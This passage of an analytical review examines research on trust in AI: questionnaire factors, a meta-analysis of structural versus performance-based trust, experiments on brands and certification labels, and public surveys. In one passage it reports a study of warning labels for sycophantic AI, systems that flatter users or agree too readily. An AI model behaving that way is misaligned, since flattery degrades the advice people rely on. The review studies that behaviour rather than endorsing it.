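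| Sun and colleagues | 1,546 + 1,426 | Four (.956) | Absent from the final scale | Too few |
| Liu and colleagues | 403 | Two (.955); three (.957) | Absent from the three dimensions | Merged with benevolence |
| Lai and colleagues | 934 | Three (.967); one (.767) | Absent by design | Too few; joined competence |
| Yankouskaya and colleagues | 752 | One (.96) | Too few | Merged with performance |

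The results in the fourth column are not evidence against a separate factor for confidence in laws and institutions, because no study could have detected one. For conduct, only PT-LLM-8 provides evidence against separating structural from performance-based trust. That evidence deserves some weight because the overlap is nearly complete and the sample is decent, but the scale's items on rule-keeping are mostly about what the chatbot writes. The label experiment by Liu and colleagues supports separating the two, although it can't distinguish honesty from goodwill.

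### A dimension called institutional credibility

At least one recent scale seems to come closer to covering structural trust. Lai and colleagues list eight recent measures of trust in AI, and one of them, a 2026 scale by Rafikova and Voronin for generative AI chatbots, has a dimension called "institutional credibility". The scale's seven other dimensions include competence, reliability and helpfulness.

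The name "institutional credibility" is promising, but it is unclear from the name whether the items concern the law, the developer or the reputation of whoever recommends the chatbot. There may also be too few items. Rafikova and Voronin adapted an existing instrument into Russian, possibly the 16-item one that Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025) developed in *Human and AI Trust* for people without technical expertise. If that is the one, and its items are spread evenly over the eight dimensions, institutional credibility has only two, which is too few for a stable factor.

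## What the meta-analysis of trust questionnaires found

Razin and Feigh's review of trust questionnaires included a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. They found that structural trust is almost as closely related to general trust as performance-based trust is, and that the relationship varies much less from study to study. But most of the studies behind that result seem to have measured confidence in guarantees and similar safeguards, not belief that anyone would keep to the rules. The figures come from the March 2023 preprint, and a journal version followed in 2024.

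### From 687 records to 15 studies

Razin and Feigh began with the 436 works mentioned in earlier literature reviews, added 54 of their own, and followed up references until they had 687 records. They then removed duplicates, theoretical papers and studies that measured only behaviour or physiology. That left 173 experimental works published up to June 2021, before the current generation of chatbots.

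The search found 62 different questionnaires. About half treat trust as a single factor, so they can't show whether it has parts. Nearly a quarter of the 62 had no evidence of reliability or validity, and about another quarter had only Cronbach's alpha, which can't show that two beliefs are separate.

The questionnaires use dozens of names for what they measure. Razin and Feigh sorted these into ten factors:

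- one general attitude that people bring with them, faith in technology
- three that depend on the situation: familiarity, situational normality and emotional response
- the "shared mental model", roughly the user's sense of how well the system understands what they are doing together
- four kinds of trust that develop with use: structural, performance-based, affective and general
- the intention to use the system

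The meta-analysis found 25 questionnaires with several factors and adequate evidence of reliability and validity. By its count, performance-based trust appears in 19 of these, affective trust in 15, general trust in 14 and structural trust in 9. These counts reflect what researchers chose to ask as well as how people think.

Razin and Feigh also sorted the results of an earlier review of trust between people, by McEvily and Tortoriello, and found the same order of frequency. Researchers had measured performance-based trust 58 times, affective trust 40 times and structural trust 22 times. Structural trust is evidently measured in research on people as well as on machines, although Razin and Feigh did the sorting in both cases.

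The meta-analysis pools the only 15 studies that had also estimated how the factors relate to one another, each with between 30 and 625 participants. Razin and Feigh's model, drawn from these studies, runs from general attitudes, through the situation, to the shared mental model. The shared mental model supports the expectations that the system shares the user's goal, can achieve it, and will follow the rules in doing so. Together, these three expectations shape general trust, which shapes the intention to use the system.

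The direction of the arrows in this model is based partly on theory. Most of the underlying estimates come from statistical models in which the researchers assumed a direction of influence, and for three relationships one study had the direction reversed. Razin and Feigh say that such models do not prove causation.

### What a partial correlation removes

The pooled figures are partial correlations. Suppose people who think a driverless taxi keeps to the rules also trust it more overall. That could be because they care about rule-keeping, or because the same people think the taxi drives well and care only about that. A partial correlation estimates how closely two sets of answers are related once a third has been taken into account:

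$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here *x* is belief in rule-keeping, *y* is general trust and *z* is belief in the taxi's accuracy. In the two invented towns, beliefs about rule-keeping and accuracy correlated at .50 (Town A) and .91 (Town B). Say that in both towns general trust correlates at .60 with rule-keeping and .65 with accuracy. For Town A the formula gives

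$$\frac{.60-.50\times.65}{\sqrt{(1-.50^2)(1-.65^2)}}=\frac{.275}{.658}\approx.42.$$

For Town B it gives about .03. Where the two beliefs are nearly one, rule-keeping has almost nothing left to contribute after accuracy.

A large partial correlation between structural and general trust would therefore be good evidence that structural trust is separate from performance-based trust, as long as the study controlled for performance. But the 15 studies controlled for different things. The online bookshop study, for instance, concentrated on four sources of trust. Usefulness, which Razin and Feigh count as the study's measure of performance-based trust, was not one of them. The result shows that guarantees matter beyond familiarity, for example, but does not show whether they matter beyond the quality of the site.

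Pooling such figures averages answers to somewhat different questions. The average can still be useful, but it doesn't estimate the effect of structural trust with performance held constant.

### Three similar links to general trust

| Link with general trust | Sources | Pooled partial correlation | 95% confidence interval | Q | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural trust | 5 | .40 | .34 to .46 | 3.26 | 0% |
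| Performance-based trust | 7 | .47 | .26 to .67 | 224.74 | 97% |
| Affective trust | 8 | .37 | .17 to .57 | 341.54 | 98% |

Razin and Feigh call the figure for structural trust "surprisingly strong" and conclude that studying performance alone may be a mistake. That conclusion seems right. Performance-based trust has the highest estimate, but its confidence interval easily includes the other two estimates, so the data don't establish a ranking.

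Some of the preprint's numbers are inconsistent. It gives the performance link a standard error of .01, which would mean an interval of roughly .45 to .49, but the printed interval is .26 to .67. The table also lists a Z-value of 5.56. A Z-value should be the estimate divided by its standard error, so an estimate of .47 implies a standard error of about .085. With the multiplier that statisticians use for seven studies (2.45), that reproduces the printed interval almost exactly. The wide interval is therefore probably right, and the .01 probably comes from a calculation that ignores differences between studies.

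Elsewhere, the link between affective and performance-based trust is .66, which falls outside its interval of .27 to .59. The row above has the same interval, so this looks like a copying error. The structural figures are consistent with each other. Dividing .40 by its Z-value of 19.45 gives .021, close to the printed standard error of .02, and using the multiplier for five studies (2.78) gives an interval of .34 to .46.

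### How much the studies disagree

The last two columns of the table describe heterogeneity, meaning differences between studies beyond what chance would produce. Q adds up the squared distances between each study's result and the pooled result, giving more weight to the more precise studies. If chance alone separated the studies, Q would on average equal its degrees of freedom (*df*), which is the number of studies minus one. I² is the share of Q in excess of that:

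$$I^2=\max\left(0,\ \frac{Q-df}{Q}\right)$$

For structural trust, with five studies, *df* is 4. Since (3.26 − 4)/3.26 is negative, I² is 0%. For performance-based trust, with seven studies, *df* is 6:

$$\frac{224.74-6}{224.74}=.973,\ \text{or about 97\%}.$$

Razin and Feigh infer from the small variation in the structural link that structural trust matters about equally in different applications, but an I² of 0% from five studies is weak evidence for that. If half the variation in results came from real differences in the link (a true I² of 50%), five studies of equal size would still produce a calculated I² of 0% about 26% of the time. With no real differences, they would do so about 59% of the time. A result of 0% is therefore only a little more than twice as likely if the true links are the same as if they differ moderately.

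Moderate variation is small in this case. With 300 respondents, fairly typical of these studies, chance alone shifts a correlation of .40 by about .05 in either direction. Real differences of the same size would put most of the true links between .30 and .50. For performance-based trust, the estimated standard deviation between studies is .21, which would put about two thirds of the true links between .26 and .68. If the structural links varied that much, a Q as low as 3.26 would occur less than one time in a hundred.

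The structural link seems steadier than the performance link, but this may be due more to the questionnaires than to people. Similar questions tend to produce similar answers, and most of the structural measures derive from the same few statements about guarantees and legal protection. The performance measures cover a wider range, from the usefulness of an online shop to the reliability of a robot.

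The relationship between situational normality and general trust is the only other one with at least three sources that shows no heterogeneity. The results from its three sources are apparently all exactly .33, with an interval of .33 to .33. Results from independent surveys rarely match that closely, and .33 is also the coefficient from the bookshop study, so the same result may have been counted more than once. The structural link can't be one repeated result, because its Q is well above zero.

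### Mostly guarantees

An appendix to the preprint lists the measures Razin and Feigh classed as structural trust. The list has ten entries, one more than the nine questionnaires they counted. The entries fall into four groups.

| What the measure covers | Entries | Entries from the 15 pooled studies |
|---|---|---|
| Structural assurance | 4 | 4 |
| Integrity, sincerity or ethics | 2 | 1 |
| "Reliance", from a scale about complacency towards automation | 1 | 0 |
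| Structural trust mixed with other factors | 3 | 0 |

The mixed entries are a poor fit. One is a robot scale's factor for behaviour and communication, which Razin and Feigh divide among structural trust, emotional response and the shared mental model. Another consists of three negative statements from Jian and colleagues' scale, which may go together only because they are negative. None of these entries comes from a pooled study, so they affect the count of questionnaires but not the .40.

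The results table gives the number of sources for each link without naming them. But exactly five of the ten entries come from pooled studies, and the link between structural and general trust has exactly five sources. Four of the five entries are structural assurance: the bookshop scale, McKnight's software scale, and the later scales by Freude and colleagues and by Park. The other is Komiak and Benbasat's measure of integrity. (The match is not certain, because another pooled study, from 2005, also measured integrity.)

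If these are the five, 1,281 of the 1,381 respondents (93 per cent) rated structural assurance. The .40 figure then mainly shows that people who feel protected by guarantees and similar safeguards also report more general trust. Razin and Feigh conclude instead that ethics and integrity are relevant to robots after all, but that conclusion would rest on the 100 people who rated integrity.

Structural assurance and structural trust differ in substance as well as in name. Someone like Chloe, who expects to be overcharged and then refunded by a court, would score high on the first and low on the second.

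Another problem is that the measures of general trust overlap with the kinds of trust they are compared with. In the bookshop study, the general trust factor includes the statement that the vendor is honest. This is the belief closest to structural trust, yet it is part of the general trust that confidence in guarantees is supposed to predict. In the software scale, general trust is a broad factor made up of beliefs about functionality, reliability and helpfulness, so any link between it and performance-based trust is partly a link between a whole and its parts.

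By the model's own logic, structural assurance should be classed with situational normality as an antecedent of trust. Razin and Feigh put situational normality among the influences that exist before an interaction and structural trust among the beliefs that people keep revising during one. But a customer normally knows about a guarantee before using the product, and most uses don't test it. Reclassifying structural assurance would leave at most six entries in the structural column, and only Komiak and Benbasat's and Malle and Ullman's would be clear cases.

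### A weak link to intended use

Structural trust has a much weaker link than performance-based trust to whether people intend to use a system. Its partial correlation with intention to use is .12, from a single source, with a confidence interval of −.02 to .38, which includes zero. The midpoint of that interval is .18 rather than .12, which suggests a misprint in one of the numbers. For performance-based trust, three sources give a partial correlation of .28, or .33 after an adjustment for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour studies with clear results.

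Razin and Feigh suggest that considerations such as performance and workload may override structural trust when people decide whether to use a system. This is plausible, since someone who is lost may use a map app despite doubts about its privacy policy.

But the partial correlation would also be small if structural trust worked through general trust, which correlates at .55 with intended use (.63 after adjustment). A statistical model that controls for general trust also removes whatever structural trust contributes by that route. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the total effect of structural trust as well as its direct effect. With a single source and an interval that includes zero, it would be unwise to conclude either that structural trust hardly affects use or that it affects use differently from performance.

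### The case for separate factors

Razin and Feigh's pooled results give little support to their argument for separating structural, affective and performance-based trust. They argue that the three deserve separate categories because different things influence them. This kind of argument is sensible, since if two of them were the same belief under different names, they should have the same causes.

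The meta-analysis says that faith in technology directly affects structural trust but apparently not affective trust. The link to structural trust rests on two sources, with an average correlation of .23 and a confidence interval of −.53 to .99, about three-quarters of the possible range. There is no pooled estimate for the link to affective trust, and elsewhere the review says that general attitudes may shape affective trust directly. It explains the link to structural trust by saying that people rely on structural assurance to protect them from strangers and new technologies, which again is about guarantees.

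Their other example is their own driving study, in which familiarity affected trust in the cars' performance but not structural trust. In the meta-analysis, however, familiarity has nearly the same partial correlation with performance-based trust (.23, from two sources) as with structural trust (.21, from one). The driving study may still be right about drivers, but the pooled figures don't show that familiarity generally affects the two kinds of trust differently.

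The 29 relationships in the results don't include the correlation between structural and performance-based trust, which would be the most useful number for the whole question. They do include a correlation of .43 between affective and structural trust, from a single source. This is far enough below 1 to suggest that the two differ, but it is a partial correlation, so it can't be used directly in a test such as Fornell–Larcker.

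The evidence is thin throughout the model. The meta-analysis reports that 15 of the 29 relationships rest on one source and five more on two. Of the nine with three or more sources, seven have high heterogeneity. Every relationship involving structural trust has only one or two sources, except its link with general trust.

The ten factors also depend on judgment. The meta-analysis describes grouping the categories "as cleanly as possible" and acknowledges that its terms may not be the best ones. Some grouping was necessary because the original names are inconsistent, and readers can use the appendix to dispute particular choices. But the grouping limits what agreement between the questionnaires can prove. If two questionnaires measure different beliefs and a reviewer classifies both as structural trust, their apparent agreement comes partly from the classification.

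*Developing AI Trust* (2024), an article that Razin co-wrote for people who test military systems, cites the review for "increasing convergence" on three main types of trust, but also mentions a lack of convergence around keywords, definitions and models. Both can be true if researchers are gradually settling on similar categories while still using different questions to measure them. The appendix suggests that this is roughly what has happened with structural trust.

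The remaining difficulty is that people in these studies typically answered the questions about structural trust and general trust in the same questionnaire. A cheerful or agreeable respondent may rate everything a little higher. If that tendency correlates at .50 with each of two otherwise unrelated answers, the answers will correlate at .50 × .50 = .25. A partial correlation that controls for a third answer, affected to the same degree, lowers this only to .20. The tendency could easily account for part of the .40, and for some of the similarity between the three kinds of trust. A researcher could avoid much of the problem by changing only a product's guarantee and comparing people who saw different versions.

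## Experiments that vary brands, certificates and legal protection

Experiments randomly assign people to see different versions of a product, so cheerful and agreeable people end up in every group. If people who read about a certificate trust a system more than people who read the same description without it, the certificate raised their trust. But most experiments on brands and certificates don't show whether these people concluded that the company follows the rules or only that certified products work better.

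### The name on the car

Cui, Tu and Itoh (2023), in *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, asked 206 Japanese drivers to imagine that nine real car makers each sold a fully automated car that could drive on any road without supervision. The cars differed only in brand name. For each maker, in random order, the drivers rated their trust in the brand and then their trust in its driving system.

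On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the driving system averaged 3.91 for the most trusted brand and 3.08 for the least trusted. Leaving aside stable differences between drivers, brand accounted for 10 per cent of the variation (partial η² = .100). The gap was about twice as large for trust in the brands themselves, which averaged 4.75 and 3.15.

Cui and colleagues also report a standardised coefficient of .652 between trust in the brand and trust in the system, which they describe as an impact. It is a correlation, because they varied the brand names and not how much people trusted the brands. Their fit statistics imply that they pooled all 1,854 ratings, so the figure partly reflects some drivers' tendency to rate everything high.

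The study didn't measure structural trust. Its questions about the driving system covered whether drivers could count on it to do its job, whether it would cope with future situations, and how much they trusted it. The brand therefore seems to have changed mainly beliefs about performance, which makes sense because a famous name reminds people of the cars sold under it for decades.

Results for one brand suggest that a company's conduct also affects trust. In a second survey, 103 other drivers wrote down words they associated with five of the brands. They wrote more words for "Brand 3" (the paper hides the real names) than for one of the two most trusted brands, yet trust in it was much lower, at 3.72 against 4.48. Almost a quarter of the words for Brand 3 concerned recent unethical events, while none of the words for the other brands did. One brand is weak evidence, but the pattern fits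 the finding by McGrath and colleagues that dishonesty lowers ratings of reliability.

Other studies of brands have had conflicting results. *Calibration of Trust Expectancies in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Forster, Kraus and colleagues, 2018) found no effect of brand reputation on trust, according to Cui and colleagues. But *Two Routes to Trust Calibration* (Kraus, Forster and colleagues, 2019) did find one in an online study of 519 people. Participants read about a partly automated car from a maker with a below-average, average or above-average reputation, along with a page of invented test results that showed either low or high reliability. Both influenced trust, though the abstract gives no effect sizes. People who enjoy thinking hard relied more on the test results than others did.

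The two papers share three authors, and both describe online studies of brand and reliability information, so a different team or a very different method can't easily explain their conflicting results. The effect of a brand may be small enough to miss. The Japanese study was more likely to detect it because each driver rated nine brands in a row, but this also encourages comparisons that someone looking at one car might never make.

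### A label that raised trust

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects of a certificate. In three experiments, people read about an AI system with or without a made-up certification label for "trustworthy AI". The first two concerned "MyJob", a fictional system that decides which job applicants get an interview. The third also used a music recommender, to test whether the label mattered less when the stakes were low.

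Participants rated the system's ability on one scale and its integrity and benevolence together on another. The table shows how many points the label added on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Label | Ability | Integrity and benevolence | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 232 in three groups | Simple | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| 2 | as above | With a list of principles | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
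| 3 (music recommender) | 846 in four groups | With a list of principles | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

In the third experiment, the results for job applications did not differ significantly from those for music. This experiment is the most informative because its sample resembled the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, while the other samples were recruited through social media and direct messages. The same simple label had about twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first, so the exact effect sizes are unreliable.

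The label clearly raised both beliefs. It raised trust in ability significantly more in the second experiment, but the difference was not significant in the other two, and in the third it pointed the other way. These results are weak evidence that the two beliefs move together, because the label concerned both of them. Participants in the third experiment read that experts had checked the system against criteria from a European Commission expert group, which requires trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness is largely a matter of performance, so participants had more or less read that the system worked better.

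The wording probably helped too, since calling a system trustworthy on its label suggests how to answer the questions that follow. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, tested the word without a certificate by giving 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word made no significant difference to judgements of specific driving scenarios, but "trustworthy" led to higher ratings of benevolence. Part of a label's effect on such ratings may therefore come from its wording rather than the organisation behind it.

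The third experiment also compared a certified system with one that participants were told "has not received a certification label". Everyone had just learned that some systems do have a label, so some of the difference could be a penalty for lacking it. De Almeida and colleagues report such a penalty. People who had seen a certified system trusted the ability of an uncertified one less.

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023), an earlier study based on 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people, also supports using labels. It found that labels can ease concerns about privacy and data protection. Privacy and data protection are closer to structural trust than a hiring system's ability is.

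### Certificates with no effect

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found almost nothing. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing up to €100,000 of an inheritance through an online bank. Each person got one of four advisers:

- an AI system with no information about its quality
- the same system with a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars
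- the same system with a mathematical proof that it works correctly
- a human adviser

| AI adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Dependability (1 to 7) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 3.16 | 4.43 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certificate | 3.06 | 4.45 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Mathematical proof | 3.04 | 4.41 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

None of the differences in trust, dependability or average investment was significant. Calculated from the published standard deviations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the certificate's effect on trust is about −0.31 to 0.11 points. The certificate is therefore unlikely to have raised trust by more than an eighth of a standard deviation in this setting.

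Tausch and colleagues suggest that the higher median investment for the proven system may show an effect on behaviour that people don't report as trust. That seems too hopeful, because people favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few different choices can change the median a lot. The median was the same with and without the certificate.

The investment results did change trust. Half the participants then read that their investments had gained 10 per cent a year for five years, and half that they had lost 3 per cent a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, and dependability was 1.36 higher, even though the text gave market conditions as one of the reasons for the result.

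The study describes its certificate unusually carefully. Participants read that TÜV had checked the system's standards and processes, but that this did not ensure that the system functioned correctly. The description of the proof said the reverse, that it guaranteed correct functioning but not the standards and processes. If certificates usually work because people infer quality from them, the disclaimer could explain why this one had no effect. But the proof's guarantee of correct functioning didn't raise trust either. The simplest explanation is that people gave little weight to either text when the money was imaginary. The questionnaire had separate items on integrity and ability, but the published comparison uses only overall trust, so it could have missed a change in one of them.

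*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered experiment, found that seals for AI systems generally did not affect trust. Participants did trust the system more when they trusted the organisation that issued the seal. This could be because a seal from a distrusted organisation offers little reassurance, but people who trust certifying bodies may also be readier to trust AI. In another experiment, summarised by the consultancy OwnYourAI, a seal made no difference to people's trust in a system that recommends breakfasts. The seal was new, so participants had no reason to respect its issuer.

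The results may be mixed because a seal helps only when people already doubt the system. Tausch and colleagues take this idea of a "trust tipping point" from research on websites. It would explain why a label helped a hiring system and not a breakfast recommender, but not why one also helped the music recommender in *Beyond Black Boxes*. The bold wording of that label and the explicit contrast with uncertified systems seem at least as important as initial doubt.

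### Inferring quality from institutions

The complexity of AI systems often hides their reliability, safety and fairness from users (*When Life Gives You AI*, 2026), so buyers have good reason to look for indirect signs of quality. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal was about business and security practices, but it raised shoppers' expectations of the products.

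Inferring accuracy from a guarantee can be sensible. Suppose that two customs-form services are 90 and 70 per cent accurate, and that each can offer the contract from the earlier example, which pays €300 for every wrong form. The contract would cost the better service an average of €30 per form and the worse one €90. If customers will pay €50 more per form for the contract, only the better service profits from offering it. A shopkeeper who sees the offer can therefore infer that the service is accurate, provided she expects the company to honour the contract.

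By contrast, a law that makes every service pay €300 puts the same obligation on the good and the bad service, so it doesn't help her choose between them. It may still lead her to expect fewer mistakes, because errors have become expensive for every service. Even so, such a law is a much cleaner way to change structural assurance than a voluntary guarantee, a seal or a famous name.

None of the brand and certificate experiments above varied legal protection, such as who pays when the system makes a mistake or whether a regulator supervises it. *When Life Gives You AI* comes closer to this. It simulates a market, varies how much sellers must disclose and how many of the systems are poor, and records what people choose. But mandatory disclosure also tells people about quality directly, so a change in their choices wouldn't show that they trusted the rule itself.

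In the survey *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), respondents considered the introduction of laws by national authorities among the most important measures for increasing trust. Such answers are a poor guide to whether a measure would increase trust. Tausch and colleagues cite survey data in which about 71 per cent of investors who had used robo-advisers considered certification very important in choosing an adviser, yet the certificate in their own experiment had no detectable effect on trust.

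### A design that separates the two beliefs

To find out which belief an institution changes, researchers need to vary accuracy and legal protection independently and measure both beliefs. In the customs example, they could create four groups. Two groups read that the service filled in 75 per cent of test forms correctly, and two read that it filled in 95 per cent correctly. Within each pair, one group learns that the law requires all such services to compensate customers for errors, and the other learns that no service has to.

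Everyone then estimates how many of the next 100 forms will be correct and how likely the company is to pay if an error costs them money. The averages below are invented to show two possible results.

| Invented averages | 75% accurate, no cover | 75% accurate, cover | 95% accurate, no cover | 95% accurate, cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs change separately** | | | | |
| Correct forms expected | 75 | 75 | 94 | 94 |
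| Chance of payment (%) | 20 | 70 | 20 | 70 |
| **Each belief affects the other** | | | | |
| Correct forms expected | 70 | 80 | 90 | 96 |
| Chance of payment (%) | 15 | 60 | 30 | 80 |

In the upper half, legal cover changes only the expected payment. In the lower half, it also raises the expected number of correct forms by 10 for the less accurate service and 6 for the more accurate one, an average of 8. Higher accuracy also raises the expected chance of payment, by 15 percentage points without cover and 20 with it.

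The law gives companies a reason to be careful, so participants who knew nothing about the service's accuracy could reasonably expect fewer errors under it. The published test result leaves them much less to infer. A further pair of groups without any test result would show how much people infer about quality from the law.

The payment question measures structural assurance rather than structural trust, so researchers would also need to ask about a rule the compensation law doesn't cover, such as keeping trade records private. If the law also raises people's confidence that the company follows that rule, they are treating one legal duty as a sign of good conduct in general.

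Researchers need a large sample to show that legal protection doesn't change people's beliefs about a system's accuracy, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, they need about 700 people with legal protection and 700 without.

Actual reliance is hard to interpret because compensation makes errors less costly. A shopkeeper might hand over more forms without thinking any better of the service or the company. If the experiment involves real money, researchers can compare how much participants delegate with how much the stated accuracy and payments would justify.

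Participants also need the same experience of the system. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed display of AI output and varied what people learned about the system beforehand. The 418 participants, all in the UK, judged 15 cases of skin lesions. An experiment with the same design could vary information about legal protection instead.

### How close the existing studies come

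Each experiment has some parts of this design. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) varied a warning, not an institution, but the table includes it because it measured the two beliefs separately.

| Experiment | What varied around the system | Did performance vary? | Beliefs compared | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Brand name | No | Trust in brand and in system | None |
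| Kraus and colleagues | Brand reputation | Yes, in test results | Trust in system | None reported |
| de Almeida and colleagues | Certificate | No | Ability; integrity with benevolence | Intention only |
| Tausch and colleagues | Certificate or proof | Yes, in later investment results | Trust, mistrust, dependability | Imaginary investment |
| OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* | Certificate | Yes, during use | Trust and vigilance | Following AI advice |
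| *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* | Warning | No | Moral and performance trust | Influence of AI advice |

The warning study gave 2,610 people either no label or one of three labels for a sycophantic AI system, meaning one that flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. A basic notice that the system was AI had no detectable effect. A warning about sycophancy lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11. A warning about its impact lowered them by 0.16 and 0.11. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that would matter, and only the drops in moral trust reached it. But the drops in the two kinds of trust differed only slightly, and a system that agrees too readily also gives worse advice, so people had reason to trust its performance less too. The warnings did little to change how much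 the advice influenced people.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues that changed a chatbot's supposed nationality remains the clearest case of one belief shifting without the other. However, it varied only the developer, not the chatbot's performance.

Judging by OwnYourAI's summary, *Certified But Imperfect* comes closest to the full design. It varied both the certificate and the system's reliability. In the study, 644 people used the system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they used it, average trust was 3.53 with a certificate and 3.19 without. Afterwards, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust, and reliability was the strongest predictor.

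The study also measured reliance. When the system was unreliable, people with a certified version followed its correct advice more often. This could mean that the certificate improved their judgement, or that it made them follow all advice more often. We can't tell which, because the summary doesn't report how often they followed incorrect advice.

When a system for identifying bacteria performed poorly, it fell further below people's expectations if it had a certificate, and this indirectly lowered their trust. They had apparently taken the certificate as a sign that the system would be accurate. If they had taken it only as evidence that the company followed the rules, it should not have made the system's mistakes more disappointing. Tausch and colleagues looked for a similar effect after failed investments and found no clear sign of one, perhaps because they had warned people that the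 certificate didn't ensure correct functioning.

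## Population surveys of trust in AI, companies and regulators

Population surveys ask people about the governments, laws and companies they live with, and use much larger samples than the experiments on brands and certificates, most of which asked about products that don't exist. People who have more confidence in these institutions tend to trust AI more and use it more often. But the surveys don't randomly assign people's confidence in institutions, so they can't show that this confidence leads people to trust AI.

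### Governments, companies and technology

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed answers from 1,099 American adults. The survey ran from May to July 2023, with a sample that matched the population on age, gender, education, income, race and region. It had separate questions about three things:

- **Governments:** how far people trust them as a part of the AI world, and two questions on whether they have the power to regulate AI (alpha .64)
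- **Companies:** how far people trust them, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether creators can control every version of an AI (alpha .76)
- **AI technology:** how far people trust chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI (alpha .90)

The question about safety and profits comes closest to structural trust because it concerns the makers' motives, while the question about control concerns competence. The questions about governments mostly concern a regulator's power, which is only part of structural assurance, since a regulator may not use its power. On scales from 1 to 7, respondents gave governments an average of 4.79 for having the power to enforce rules on AI but only 3.09 for trust.

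The table shows how the answers correlate. "Exposure" combines how often people encounter AI systems with how often they come across news or stories about AI.

| | Trust in companies | Trust in AI technology | Exposure | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in governments, trust question only | .68 | .62 | .42 | −.28 | −.20 |
| Trust in governments, all three questions | .50 | .39 | .26 | −.05 | −.01 |
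| Trust in companies | – | .67 | .41 | −.41 | −.26 |
| Trust in AI technology | .67 | – | .49 | −.46 | −.38 |

Bullock and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of trust are distinct because the correlations between them are all below .90, a limit they take from Rönkkö and Cho. That limit is meant for correlations corrected for measurement error, and these are uncorrected. A rough correction, dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' alphas, raises the correlation between trust in governments and trust in companies from .50 to .72, and between trust in companies and trust in technology from .67 to .81. Both are still below .90, so the conclusion holds, but by a smaller margin.

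Answers about governments correlate less with answers about companies and technology mainly because of the questions about power. On the one question that uses the word "trust", answers about governments correlate with those about companies (.68) and technology (.62) about as strongly as answers about companies and technology correlate with each other. Some of the .68 may come from wording, because the trust questions about governments and companies begin the same way. Even so, these Americans seem to have distinguished a government's power from a company's conduct more clearly than they distinguished one kind of trust from another.

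### Who wants AI slowed down

Bullock and colleagues also measured support for slowing AI development and for banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train it, and sentient machines. Support averaged 4.79 for slowing development and 4.71 for the bans, on the same scale from 1 to 7.

Bullock and colleagues then estimated how each kind of trust relates to this support, holding constant the other two and characteristics such as age and income. For slowing AI, the standardised coefficients were .23 for trust in governments, −.27 for companies and −.37 for technology. They conclude that people with more trust in government favour regulation. But without these controls, the table shows a correlation of −.05 for trust in government, which is practically zero.

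Both figures are correct. People who trust governments also tend to trust companies and AI, and trust in those goes with less support for slowing AI. Ignoring the small role of age, income and so on, the three routes add up to the correlation:

$$.23 + .50\times(-.27) + .39\times(-.37) \approx -.05$$

People who trust governments more are keener to slow AI only when compared with people who trust companies and the technology just as much but governments less. With the single trust question, the coefficient shrinks to .09, and the simple correlation is clearly negative (−.28).

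Distrust of companies is more clearly linked to demand for regulation, since its correlation and coefficient have the same sign. The coefficient for trust in companies shrinks from −.27 to −.14 for slowing AI, and from −.11 to about zero for bans, once the model includes perceived risk. Perceived risk measures how far people expect AI to harm them, others or future generations, and its coefficients are much larger, at .49 for slowing AI and .59 for bans.

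Distrust may still matter. Someone who thinks AI companies put profits first has a reason to expect harm, so distrust may act partly by raising perceived risk. It is equally possible that people who fear AI come to distrust whoever builds it. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

### Wanting a law and having confidence in one

Structural assurance concerns the protection people think they already have, which is different from support for new rules. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) measured both. Its online survey, a project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The survey is the fourth in a series and apparently still the latest. Seventy per cent of respondents said AI needs regulation, but only 43 per cent thought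 current laws and safeguards were adequate.

Support for regulating AI can be higher among people who have less confidence in existing regulation. Among people with high incomes, 69 per cent thought existing regulation was sufficient and 54 per cent wanted AI to be regulated. Among people with low incomes, only 28 per cent thought existing regulation was sufficient and more than 70 per cent wanted AI to be regulated. A researcher who used agreement that "AI should be regulated" to measure confidence in the law would therefore greatly overestimate that confidence in the low-income group.

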